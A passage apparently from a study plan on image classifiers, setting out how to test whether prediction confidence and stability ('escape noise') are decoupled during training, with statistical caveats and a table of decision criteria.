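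If one series is perfectly flat, the correlation is undefined, because the formula divides by a standard deviation of zero. If it is nearly flat, the result depends on tiny movements. For example, if escape noise rises linearly with confidence from 0.200 to 0.202, the correlation is 1, although escape noise has changed by only 1%. If the true escape noise is constant and sampling error makes the estimates vary, the correlation over 12 checkpoints will be above 0.5 or below −0.5 about one time in ten.

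Researchers can test whether average stability stays flat during training by measuring how much it changes in each seed and deciding in advance how small a change counts as flat. This is better than adding checkpoints, because neighbouring epochs resemble each other and aren't independent observations. Suppose the limit is 10%, and the change between epochs 20 and 100 averages 3% across five seeds, with a standard deviation of 4%. The 95% confidence interval is about −2% to 8%, which is within the limit, so the researchers could call stability flat. With a standard deviation of 10%, they could not, because the interval would be about −9% to 15%, which exceeds the limit.

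### Results that would support or refute decoupling

Decoupling could mean that average confidence and average stability change separately during training, or that confidence does not predict which images are stable. The study could support one of these claims and refute the other. The limits in the table are reasonable but are not established standards, and the researchers would need to set them before training.

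| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Average confidence rises by at least 0.1 and stability changes by less than 10%, in both training and test images | The averages are decoupled |
| The same, but temperature-adjusted confidence is also flat | Logit scale can explain the decoupling of the averages |
| Average stability rises by more than 10% along with confidence | The averages are not decoupled |
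| Escape noise is flat under activation noise of fixed size, but not under scaled activation noise | The flat curve depends on the size of the activations |
| From epoch 50 on, the rank correlation between margin and stability among correct predictions is below 0.2 in every seed | Confidence and stability are decoupled across images |
| The same correlation is above 0.6 in every seed | They are not decoupled across images, whatever the averages do |

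A rank correlation between 0.2 and 0.6 would mean that confidence predicts some of the variation in stability but leaves much unexplained. The partial correlation with the C-score would then show whether the unexplained part contains useful information about the training images. If that partial correlation were near zero, escape noise might still be worth measuring for its own sake, but not as a guide to which images are typical.
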